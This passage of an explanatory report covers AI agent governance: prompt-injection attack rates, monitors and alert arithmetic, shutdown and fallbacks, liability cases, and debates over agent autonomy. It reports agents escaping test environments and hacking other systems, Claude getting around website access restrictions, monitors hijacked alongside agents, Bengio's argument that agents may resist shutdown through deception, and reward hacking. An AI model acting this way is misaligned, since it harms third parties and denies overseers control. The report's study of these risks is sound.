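| Booking | Traveller's details and card | No | Yes, to the booking service only |
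| Expenses | Calendar and receipts | Yes | No |

The search part must return its results in a fixed form, such as a flight number, times and a price, which the scaffold checks against the booking service. Free text could carry an instruction from a web page. The fixed form omits useful remarks, such as that the fare excludes a cabin bag, unless the designer has made a field for them. A hostile page could still push an expensive flight to the top of the results, so the approval before the purchase remains necessary.

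### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, in its models' system cards. The results depend heavily on what the agent is using. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, that figure would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others.

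In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. This suggests that an agent's surroundings can matter as much as its training. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) went further and took the result as proof that the risk depends on the actions available and not on the model, but the two tests probably differed in other ways.

Attacks on browser agents now succeed much less often. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards against an attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each environment. About 1% of attacks succeeded, which the company still considered a meaningful risk. *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* reports results for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. In 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the training, attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards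 and 0.5% with them.

In coding, VentureBeat reported a rate of 7.03% for Opus 4.8 on single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. Both are worse than the older model's zero, most likely because the tests or the attackers had changed, which is a reason not to read figures from different cards as a single trend.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, did best. Anthropic reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

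Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but the true failure rate on scenarios of this kind could still be as high as about 2.3%, and attackers can invent other kinds. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

OpenAI's own figures show a similar gap between attacks by users and attacks by strangers. Cross reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% in October 2026 against direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% against instructions in outside material. If the second score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about one in 35 got through. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells security services, but its successful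 attacks are still evidence that the models are vulnerable.

For a company offering the trip assistant, losses depend on both these rates and the agent's permissions. Suppose it handles 100,000 trips a month and one in 1,000 runs into a hostile page, for a total of 100 attacks. About 32 would succeed at the 31.5% rate, and one every two months at 0.5%. If the attacker spends the card's full limit each time, a $10,000 card would lead to average monthly losses of $315,000 at the higher rate and $5,000 at the lower. With the $500 single-use card, they would be $15,750 and $250. The number of attacks would also change, because an attacker who found a method that worked would put it on many more pages, though a lower card limit would give them less reason to.

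## Monitoring the agent, stopping it and assigning responsibility

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, and no filter will stop every attack. Somebody then has to notice the harm, stop the agent and bear the loss. It isn't obvious who that should be, because one company may have trained the model, another may have built the product around it, and the user wrote the instruction.

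### Three parties and seven practices

In December 2023 OpenAI published the fullest attempt of the period to address this, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of finding the ingredients locally, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

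Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, the deployer and the user. The model developer trains the model, which largely determines what the agent can do and how it tends to behave. The deployer builds and runs the product, including its tools, its standing instructions and the screen the user sees. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. Companies can share a role or hold more than one. If a small firm built a scheduling assistant on GPT-4 using OpenAI's tools, OpenAI was the model developer and shared the role of deployer with the firm.

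The seven practices are:

1. Test whether the agent is suitable for the task.
2. Limit its actions, and require approval for the important ones.
3. Give it sensible default behaviour, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money.
4. Let the user see what it does and why.
5. Have a second automatic system monitor it.
6. Make its actions traceable to a person or company.
7. Make sure that people can always stop it.

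Shavit and colleagues listed open questions for each practice and made no strong recommendation about who should be held responsible for harm. When they published the work, they also announced research grants of $10,000 to $100,000.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" has some large omissions, which it acknowledges. None of its practices covers protecting an agent from attackers who try to hijack it, although this was expected to be a significant challenge. Given how prompt injection has developed since, that is the biggest gap. The paper also leaves out methods for training a reliable model, because they were changing too fast, and how two companies that share a role should divide its duties.

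### Action logs and the model's own account

Shavit and colleagues recommended giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions. She can review many more actions this way than she could approve one by one, and the agent doesn't have to wait for her. But she sees each action only after it has happened, so they advised that actions reviewed this way should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

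For the business trip, the record of the purchase might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Spend at most $500 on flights" | The user |
| Reasoning | "F7 is the cheapest flight that lands before the meeting" | The model |
| Action | `book_flight("F7", card="company")` | The model's output, copied by the scaffold |
| Approval | 14:01, for F7 at $420, landing at 12:40 | The scaffold |
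| Result | $420 charged, with a booking reference | The travel site |
| Versions | The model and scaffold in use that day | The scaffold |

Suppose the sales manager misses the start of her meeting and complains. If an earlier entry shows that the calendar returned the wrong time, the agent did nothing wrong. If the calendar was right but the approval screen showed a different landing time from the one on the travel site, the deployer has a fault to fix. If both were correct, she could have seen that the flight was too late before she approved it.

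The agent's written reasoning is the weakest evidence in the table. Shavit and colleagues called it convenient, but they cited early research in which models sometimes reached an answer without relying on the reasoning they had written. The sentence about F7 therefore doesn't prove that the model compared the fares. The search results in the log are better evidence, because they show which fares it received. An explanation the agent gives afterwards, like the one Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin, is even weaker evidence.

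An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal something that should be investigated, such as a plan to get around a spending limit. Harmless reasoning is only weak evidence that an action is harmless. The volume of text is also a problem, since an agent can produce thousands of words for each action.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the services an agent uses can keep logs too. The travel site's log covers only what happened on the site, not the whole run as the deployer's does, but it doesn't depend on the deployer's honesty or competence. If the deployer has a record of one purchase and the travel site has records of two, the agent probably repeated a request whose confirmation got lost.

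One reason to keep logs for a long time is that some harm is discovered only months later, for example when an auditor checks the expense reports. But these logs contain the user's appointments, receipts and travel plans. Chan and colleagues warned that as agents take over more of a person's errands, information about the agent becomes information about the person. They suggested collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving each party only the access it needs. A regulator studying trends might see only totals, while an investigator with a good reason could see one user's records.

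Agents vary widely in how much of their work they let users see. Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 leading agents up to the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Ten gave users detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summaries of the reasoning. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

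### The arithmetic of alarms

A company with thousands of users can't have people read every log, so it needs a monitor, a second automatic system that checks the agent's actions as they happen or afterwards. The monitor can be another language model or a simpler program. Even if it is accurate, most of its alarms will be false, because harmful actions are rare.

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 correct alerts (10 × 0.9) and about 100 false ones (9,990 × 0.01), so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

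In general, if h of N actions are harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = hd / [hd + (N − h)f]

Since N − h is so much larger than h, lowering f usually helps more than raising d:

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
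|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If each alert takes three minutes to check, 109 alerts take a reviewer almost five and a half hours. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, the reviewer may well dismiss a real one, just as users stop reading approval requests. If the reviewer overlooks half of the real alerts, the number of harmful actions caught falls from 9 to 4.5.

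Another option is to monitor fewer actions. If each trip takes twelve actions, including one purchase, 10,000 actions cover about 833 trips and as many purchases. If five of the ten harmful actions are wrong purchases, a monitor that checks only purchases, with the original accuracy, will raise about 4.5 real alerts and 8 false ones, so more than a third are real. It will miss the other five harmful actions, but those may be easier to reverse.

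Monitoring also costs money. Shavit and colleagues noted that checking everything with the same model could double the computing bill, or more than double it if the monitor writes out its reasoning. They worried that competing deployers would cut back on monitoring to undercut one another on price. A smaller model is cheaper and may be good enough, because recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the task correctly. However, a capable agent may misbehave in ways that a smaller model misses.

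The monitor can also fail at the same time as the agent. A hostile web page that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads the same page, and then nobody will receive an alert. Claude Code's automatic screen avoids some of this risk by not reading tool results, but a monitor that doesn't read the travel site's reply can't detect that the fare changed.

A monitor can check an agent's activity without keeping the data. Chan and colleagues compared this to a filter that deletes abusive messages without storing anybody's chats. Some cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging, as long as an automatic system checked for abuse as it happened. This protects privacy, but the monitor can detect only problems that are identifiable at the time. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending card numbers. Someone has to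 compare many runs to notice slower patterns, such as an agent always picking the same overpriced hotel chain.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent that stops halfway can leave other people with the wrong information. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when the user shuts it down. Two people now expect a meeting that the others know nothing about.

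Their solution is for the agent to prepare a fallback before it starts. If the agent stops, crashes or loses its internet connection, a script already in place tells the two people that the meeting may not happen. The script has to change during the run, because before the first invitation there is nobody to notify, and after the fifth the best fallback may be to leave the meeting alone. Ordinary code can update the list of recipients after each invitation. Having the model write the message at the last moment would be risky, since the user may be stopping the agent because the model is malfunctioning.

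The business trip needs a different fallback at each stage:

| When the agent stops | What it may leave behind | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–3, choosing a flight | Nothing | None |
| Steps 4–6, filling in the booking | A seat on hold | Release the seat, or tell the user when the hold expires |
| Step 7, confirming the purchase | A charge whose outcome is unknown | Check the list of bookings and tell the user what it shows |
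| Steps 8–12, calendar and expenses | A ticket without a calendar entry or a finished expense report | Send the user the receipt and a list of the remaining steps |

Shavit and colleagues conceded that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that some might themselves require an agent.

The stop control, like the limits on steps and spending, belongs in the scaffold, which should stop carrying out actions once the user presses the button. If the scaffold has frozen, the user can withdraw the agent's credentials by cancelling the card at the bank or revoking its access to her calendar. She can also withdraw only some of them. For example, if she cancels only the card, the agent can no longer spend money but can still record the flights in her calendar.

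Withdrawing credentials doesn't cancel a purchase request that the agent has already sent. It can also disable the fallback, because a script can't notify the two guests if the user has just revoked all access to her email. The fallback therefore needs its own credential with very narrow permissions, perhaps to send one fixed message to people the agent has already contacted.

Agents can also start other agents. If a trip assistant starts five sub-agents to search for flights and hotels, and each of them starts five more, 31 agents are running (1 + 5 + 25). If the user stops only the first, another could still book a room. Shavit and colleagues wanted the original user to be able to stop all of them, but Chan and colleagues noted that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another. The scaffold can keep a list of the sub-agents it started and give them temporary credentials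 that expire when the first agent stops. The scaffold can't control a copy that an agent starts through an outside service in this way.

If the user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the company that runs the data centre may have to. Shavit and colleagues suggested that these companies could bear some of the responsibility for harm they could have stopped, and that some shutdowns might be automatic, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. But a mass shutdown could leave a deployer's staff with far more work than they can handle. A deployer that handles 100,000 trips a month has about 3,300 a day. If 1% normally need a person to finish them, its staff expect about 33 cases a day, but a shutdown could leave them with all 3,300.

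Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n. A product may have a stop button that its documentation omits, but that does little to help a user who needs it in a hurry. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

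Microsoft now proposes to build acceptance of shutdown into its models. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reported in September that the draft code covers the company's in-house AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the draft runs to 37 pages and that Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal, a technology magazine for educators, reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the time, Microsoft had not used the draft in training.

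The rule closely resembles the 2023 proposal by Shavit and colleagues to rank "shut down gracefully when requested by the user" above an agent's other goals. They allowed exceptions, such as when an agent is assisting in a life-threatening emergency. A model that accepts shutdown is safer than one that resists it, but the agent still needs a stop control in the scaffold.

### Identifying the agent to other people

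A travel company that receives a suspicious booking can't read the deployer's log and may not even know that an agent made the booking. Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which show that an AI agent is involved in an interaction and may also show which one. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent.

An identifier can also link to what Chan and colleagues called an agent card. The card might record the model the agent runs on, its results in safety tests, its tools and permissions, and the companies and user behind it. A service could then refuse agents that don't meet its security standards.

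Suppose the trip assistant's requests to the travel site carry the deployer's name and a number for the run. If the site sees 40 bookings in a minute under one number, it can block that run and send the number to the deployer, which looks up the log and contacts the user. The site doesn't need to know the user's name. Shavit and colleagues similarly wanted identification to remain optional in many situations, to limit surveillance, but thought services could demand it for payments and private data.

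The identifier is useful only if other programs can't easily fake it. Browsers already send a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser, but any program can send the same text. A digital signature is much harder to forge, but Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents, ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. Seven agents published a stable string and the internet addresses they used. Six used strings like Chrome's and ordinary home or local connections, so they looked like human visitors.

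Deployers have a reason not to identify their agents, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Voluntary identification will probably remain rare unless websites offer something in return, such as a promise to admit identified agents.

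### Who pays for the ticket to Japan

All three parties in the cheesecake example could have prevented the purchase, and so could the airline:

- The developer could have made the model better at following the user's intentions. But developers can't yet guarantee how a model will behave, and this one may never have expected its model to be buying groceries.
- The deployer could have required approval before any purchase. It also chose the tools, and nobody needs an airline's booking system to buy cream cheese.
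- The user could have declined to give purchasing authority to a system widely known to be unreliable. This is a weaker argument if the deployer advertised the product as safe for shopping.
- The airline could have required a person to confirm the purchase, although it would have had to apply the rule to everyone unless it could tell that the buyer was an agent.

Shavit and colleagues feared that the parties would blame each other, or that the loss would fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented it. They argued that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, because otherwise nobody has an incentive to prevent the next one. They also wanted the parties that can reduce harm most efficiently to have that incentive.

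A rough calculation suggests that the deployer can prevent such mistakes at a lower cost than the user. If an agent mistakenly buys a $1,500 plane ticket in one of every 1,000 grocery orders, the average loss is $1.50 per order. A user who spends $0.50 worth of time checking each order and catches half of the mistakes saves $0.75, for a net gain of $0.25. A deployer that caps grocery orders at $100 can prevent nearly the whole loss, probably for less than a cent per order. If the deployer has to pay for the ticket, it has a strong reason to add the cap.

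Who is responsible can depend on the setting. Shavit and colleagues compared a diagnostic agent in a hospital, where more responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, with the same kind of agent sold to consumers, where more may fall on the company behind the app. Similarly, the sales manager's employer would have a weaker claim if it had removed the deployer's spending cap to allow for expensive flights.

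"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" expressed the hope that society would agree on basic practices for each party, so that after an accident people could ask who had departed from them. A deployer that let its agent spend money without approval would then find it hard to defend itself. This is sensible, but in 2023 many of the practices were still too vague to serve as a test. For example, a requirement to monitor the agent doesn't specify whether a monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions is good enough.

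### Air Canada's chatbot

An early case concerned what Air Canada's chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the website, did not allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

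In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him inaccurate information. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, in effect treating it as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another.

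The *Moffatt* decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a seller's own chatbot, which took no action on Moffatt's behalf. If a travel company's own agent quotes the sales manager a fare of $420 and then charges her $448, the decision supports her claim. It helps her less if one company provides the assistant and another sells the ticket, because the airline has made no false statement.

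US law also tends to favour the airline in that situation. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which software can form a contract even if no one reviewed what it did. The airline can therefore probably hold the user to the ticket, and she would have to recover the money from the deployer, whose terms of service may limit what it owes her.

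### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet agent was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop when asked. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon for the time being. The court thought Amazon would probably win, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

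On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as calling the agent "a tool, not a person". They concluded that it was the customer who had accessed Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's tool.

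The conclusion depended on how the software works. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Cooley, explains that Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions that the user's computer carries out. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity never communicated with Amazon directly. The judges indicated that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or more direct contact with a website.

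The ruling could matter to many other deployers. ChatGPT agent, for example, runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so its requests don't pass through the user's machine. Choosing where to run the browser is therefore also a legal decision. Under this ruling, an agent in the user's own browser may protect the deployer better, despite its security drawbacks.

The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a wrong purchase. It also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, raised the possibility that Amazon might be able to sue users if they are the ones who access the site. He was concerned that people could face legal trouble for unknowingly breaking a website's terms, but also that website owners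 need some way to keep out unwanted programs.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, a new agent from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

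For now, a deployer in Perplexity's position has some protection from anti-hacking law in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, and the user, rather than the deployer, may be breaking a contract. Few users are likely to know this, so the deployer of a trip assistant should check each travel site's terms and warn users.

Users have also taken deployers to court. Chen (2026) reported on 30 November that a class action against Perplexity concerns whether a setting for access to the user's browsing history worked in its Comet browser (*Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). A deployer that offers a permission setting may have to answer for what happens when the setting fails.

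### Regulators and public information

None of these cases established a general rule on who pays for an agent's mistakes, and new legislation covers only some of those mistakes. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised directive on defective products that treats software, including AI, as a product. Under it, consumers can claim for injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the price of an unwanted ticket.

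The EU's AI Act focuses more on the companies that develop the models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such tests. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine might encourage better containment, but it wouldn't compensate the owners of the hacked systems.

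Anyone who wants to show that a company was careless will also find little public evidence. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the underlying model. Companies were more open about what their agents could do than about safety, which Leon Staufer called "a weaker form of safety washing" in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

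The study used only public information, so some companies may have run tests they did not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Testing the model alone would not settle who is responsible. Most of the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with another company's tools and instructions added. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that in such cases no single company bears clear responsibility. If the trip assistant books the wrong day, the developer can blame the deployer's calendar tool, and the deployer can blame the developer's model. A complete log would often show which is right, but the deployer usually holds it.

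## Deciding how much autonomy to offer

A deployer that doesn't want to pay for wrong tickets can have its agent do less on its own. But the user then has to do more of the work, and at some point she may as well book the trip herself. The companies of 2023 chose very different levels of autonomy, each with a reasonable argument.

### Four strategies in 2023

Auto-GPT and Lindy's "AI employees" appealed to users because they were supposed to work unattended, leaving the user free to be elsewhere. An agent that needs its user for every step can't offer that freedom. Kanjun Qiu of Imbue made the case for unattended agents well, although her company wasn't selling one. She told Latent Space that people are stuck at their screens because nothing happens on a computer unless they are there working on it. She wanted to trust hers to pay the bills and work out her travel plans.

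Adept limited its agent to workflows that it or the customer had set up and tested. This makes failures easier to find beforehand, but someone has to build each workflow. If a workflow for expense reports takes four hours to build and saves ten minutes per report, it has saved as much time as it took to build after 24 reports. An accounts department might file that many in a morning, while a sales manager who files two a month would need a year.

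Microsoft kept a person in charge of each action. It told Reuters that it wanted AI "copilots" rather than autopilots, and its office copilot drafted emails, reports and presentations for the user to correct. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity, also chose a supervised copilot because an agent could go wrong in so many ways. Carrier Management quotes his advice to "constantly supervise it like a mom". A copilot saves time only if checking its work is quicker than doing the work, which is usually true of an email and less often of a spreadsheet.

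Imbue used agents in-house but held off on selling them. Qiu argued that there is a right time to bring a technology to market, and pointed out that Apple had worked on the iPhone for ten years. She said agents could get about 80% of the way, as self-driving cars had, but the rest was the difficult part. Div Garg of MultiOn said OpenAI was cautious too, and did not want to release an open-ended agent before it fully understood the problems.

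Holding an agent back from customers avoids harming them, but it limits what a company can learn. Imbue's users were engineers who could read a log and repair the agent, so Imbue could not learn from them how a sales manager would word a request or what she would fail to notice.

### Bengio on subgoals

Some researchers thought developers should not build unattended agents, however well they worked. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told Reuters in July 2023 that future agents might act on unexpected goals of their own. He said that without a person checking every action, they could do something criminal or harmful.

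Bengio argues that an agent has to form subgoals to reach a goal, and that the person who set the goal doesn't choose them. In *AI Scientists*, an essay from May 2023 that he later reworded, he gives the example of an agent told to cure cancer, which might decide to disrupt a particular molecular pathway. That subgoal is welcome, but almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off, so a capable agent might also try to prevent a shutdown, perhaps by deceiving people. Developers can't list the subgoals in advance and rule out the bad ones.

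Bengio's alternative is an AI that doesn't act. What he calls an AI Scientist reads data and generates theories that could explain it, each with a probability, P(theory | data). A second network uses those theories to answer questions. It can also estimate whether a proposed action would do harm:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

The sum runs over all the plausible theories. If the result is above a small threshold that people have chosen, the system blocks the action.

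Suppose the trip assistant has clicked "Confirm purchase" and the page has frozen. One theory, which is 90% likely, is that the purchase failed and a second click would do no harm. The other is that it went through and a second click would buy another ticket. The probability of harm across both theories is 10%, far above a threshold of, say, 0.1%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would put the risk at zero and click again. Bengio thinks current training methods can produce models that make this mistake.

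*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the proposal under the name Scientist AI and suggests using it as a guardrail for agents that companies build despite the danger. In his April talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) also presented it as a possible route to safe agents. He was still pursuing the idea in January 2026, when he told Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) at the World Economic Forum about his plan for an AI with no hidden agenda.

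The products' record supports part of this argument. When Claude got around access restrictions on real websites in 2026, it was pursuing subgoals that nobody had given it in order to finish its assigned tasks. The damage was slight, however, and most of users' losses from agents have come from plain mistakes, such as deleting files or buying eggs the user didn't want.

In 2023, Bengio proposed having a person check every action, but this has worked badly. Users of Claude Code approved nearly every request, and hired testers let most dangerous commands through. His later idea, an automatic guardrail, has worked better, at least in the simpler form of Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked most of the same commands. But auto mode offers nothing like the guarantee Bengio wants, which depends on good probability estimates. Exact probabilities are impossible to calculate in practice, so he hopes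 large neural networks can approximate them.

It is also easy to turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. Auto-GPT turned GPT-4 into an agent just by running the commands in its answers, and somebody could do the same with any system that can answer "how do I achieve this?". Bengio recognises this, and calls his question-answering network the AI Agent. The only part of his design that has no goals and makes no plans is the part that proposes theories, which would be of little use to a sales manager.

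### Harms that spread beyond the user

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, made a broader case, mentioning ACT-1, ChatGPT's plugins and Auto-GPT as early examples. Alan Chan also led the later work on agent identifiers. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it:

- Underspecification: the user states a goal without saying how to reach it, as in "get me to Chicago for the meeting".
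- Directness of impact: the system's actions affect the world without a person in between, as when it pays for the ticket.
- Goal-directedness: the system behaves as if it were built to achieve a measurable objective, such as the lowest fare.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, as when the choice of flight limits the choice of hotel.

Describing autonomy as several characteristics is more useful to a designer than a single scale, because each characteristic can change separately. Adept's Workflows kept ACT-1's directness but removed most of its underspecification. A copilot accepts a vague request but leaves the final action to the user.

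Many of the harms that concerned Chan and colleagues would not show up in any single run. They cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed to higher rents across the United States, though its individual recommendations might not have looked alarming. They also expected power to move from the public to the few companies able to train large models, and perhaps away from people altogether as organisations handed more decisions to AI systems. They worried too about reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. In one boat-racing game, a program learned to collect points by driving in circles and never finished the race.

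They predicted that developers would overcome the agents' limitations or ignore them under pressure to deploy. Both happened, as models improved greatly and OpenAI sold Operator while it still sometimes failed to ask before acting. The prediction about concentration also seems right, since three companies supply the models behind most of the leading agents. The loss of collective control is harder to judge because the history of travel and coding assistants offers little evidence either way.

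Chan and colleagues suggested banning systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as finance, health care and the military. Regulators would first need a way to measure agency, which the four characteristics don't yet provide.

### Mitchell and colleagues on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line at a particular level. Their scale has five, depending on how much of the program the model controls. Applied to products and designs from earlier years, it looks like this:

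| Level | What the model determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Inflection's Pi |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | A help line that sends requests to travel or to expenses |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | ChatGPT with a single plugin |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Operator |
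| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Auto-GPT running its own programs |

They then considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level, while others grow with autonomy, above all those to safety, privacy and security. More autonomy can also make agents more helpful and efficient. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify its risks, and recommended semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

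Their main historical example is from 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human judgement before an irreversible act. It also shows that such judgement needs a second source of information, which the officers had but a user approving a flight booking from the agent's own summary lacks.

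Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent in two different ways. Their introduction describes one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table mentions only writing and running code. By the table's definition, nearly every modern coding agent is fully autonomous, including one in a sandbox with no internet access. An agent that can click through a bank's website ranks lower, though it could do its user far more harm. The introduction's definition is much better, and it makes an agent's permissions matter more than its ability to program.

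### Qiu's answer, and the pull of the market

Qiu thought engineers could build trust into agents. She thought agents that work from start to finish without explaining themselves would probably arrive, but said users shouldn't want them, because people need to see what an agent is considering and change it along the way. She compared the agents of 2023 to the computers of the 1960s, which programmers had to instruct in tiny steps. Better languages later let many more people write programs easily, and Qiu expected better tools to do the same for agents.

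Engineering answers the objection that agents are unreliable better than it answers Bengio's objection. An interface that shows an agent's reasoning helps users catch ordinary mistakes but may not reveal a hidden subgoal. Engineering has still achieved a great deal, for instance against prompt injection. The most dependable improvements, such as single-use cards, sandboxes and held purchases, limit what an agent can do, so nobody has to trust it.

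Supporters of autonomy can also argue that someone will build these systems whatever the critics say. Chan and colleagues describe the economic reasons, though they regret them. An agent that needs less supervision costs less to use, and one that chooses its own method can find solutions people would miss. They cite a move that baffled onlookers when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A company that refuses to sell agents may also lose customers to one that sells them.

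Perplexity's history fits this argument. In 2023 its chief executive compared AI to a baby. Two years later the company was selling a browser agent and fighting Amazon in court over whether the agent could shop on Amazon's site. Programmers also switched off approvals as soon as they could.

But what people want depends on the task. In CNBC's *AI agents are having a 'ChatGPT moment'* (2024), Qiu said Imbue's research found that people didn't want to delegate tasks to a general assistant, because they couldn't fully trust it. Even after two years, she found it hard to hand new tasks to her own human assistant, whom she called "amazing". Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, said agents would have to be "many times" better before people let them sign documents or transfer money. Programmers delegate more readily, probably because they can test the results.

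### What happened to the companies

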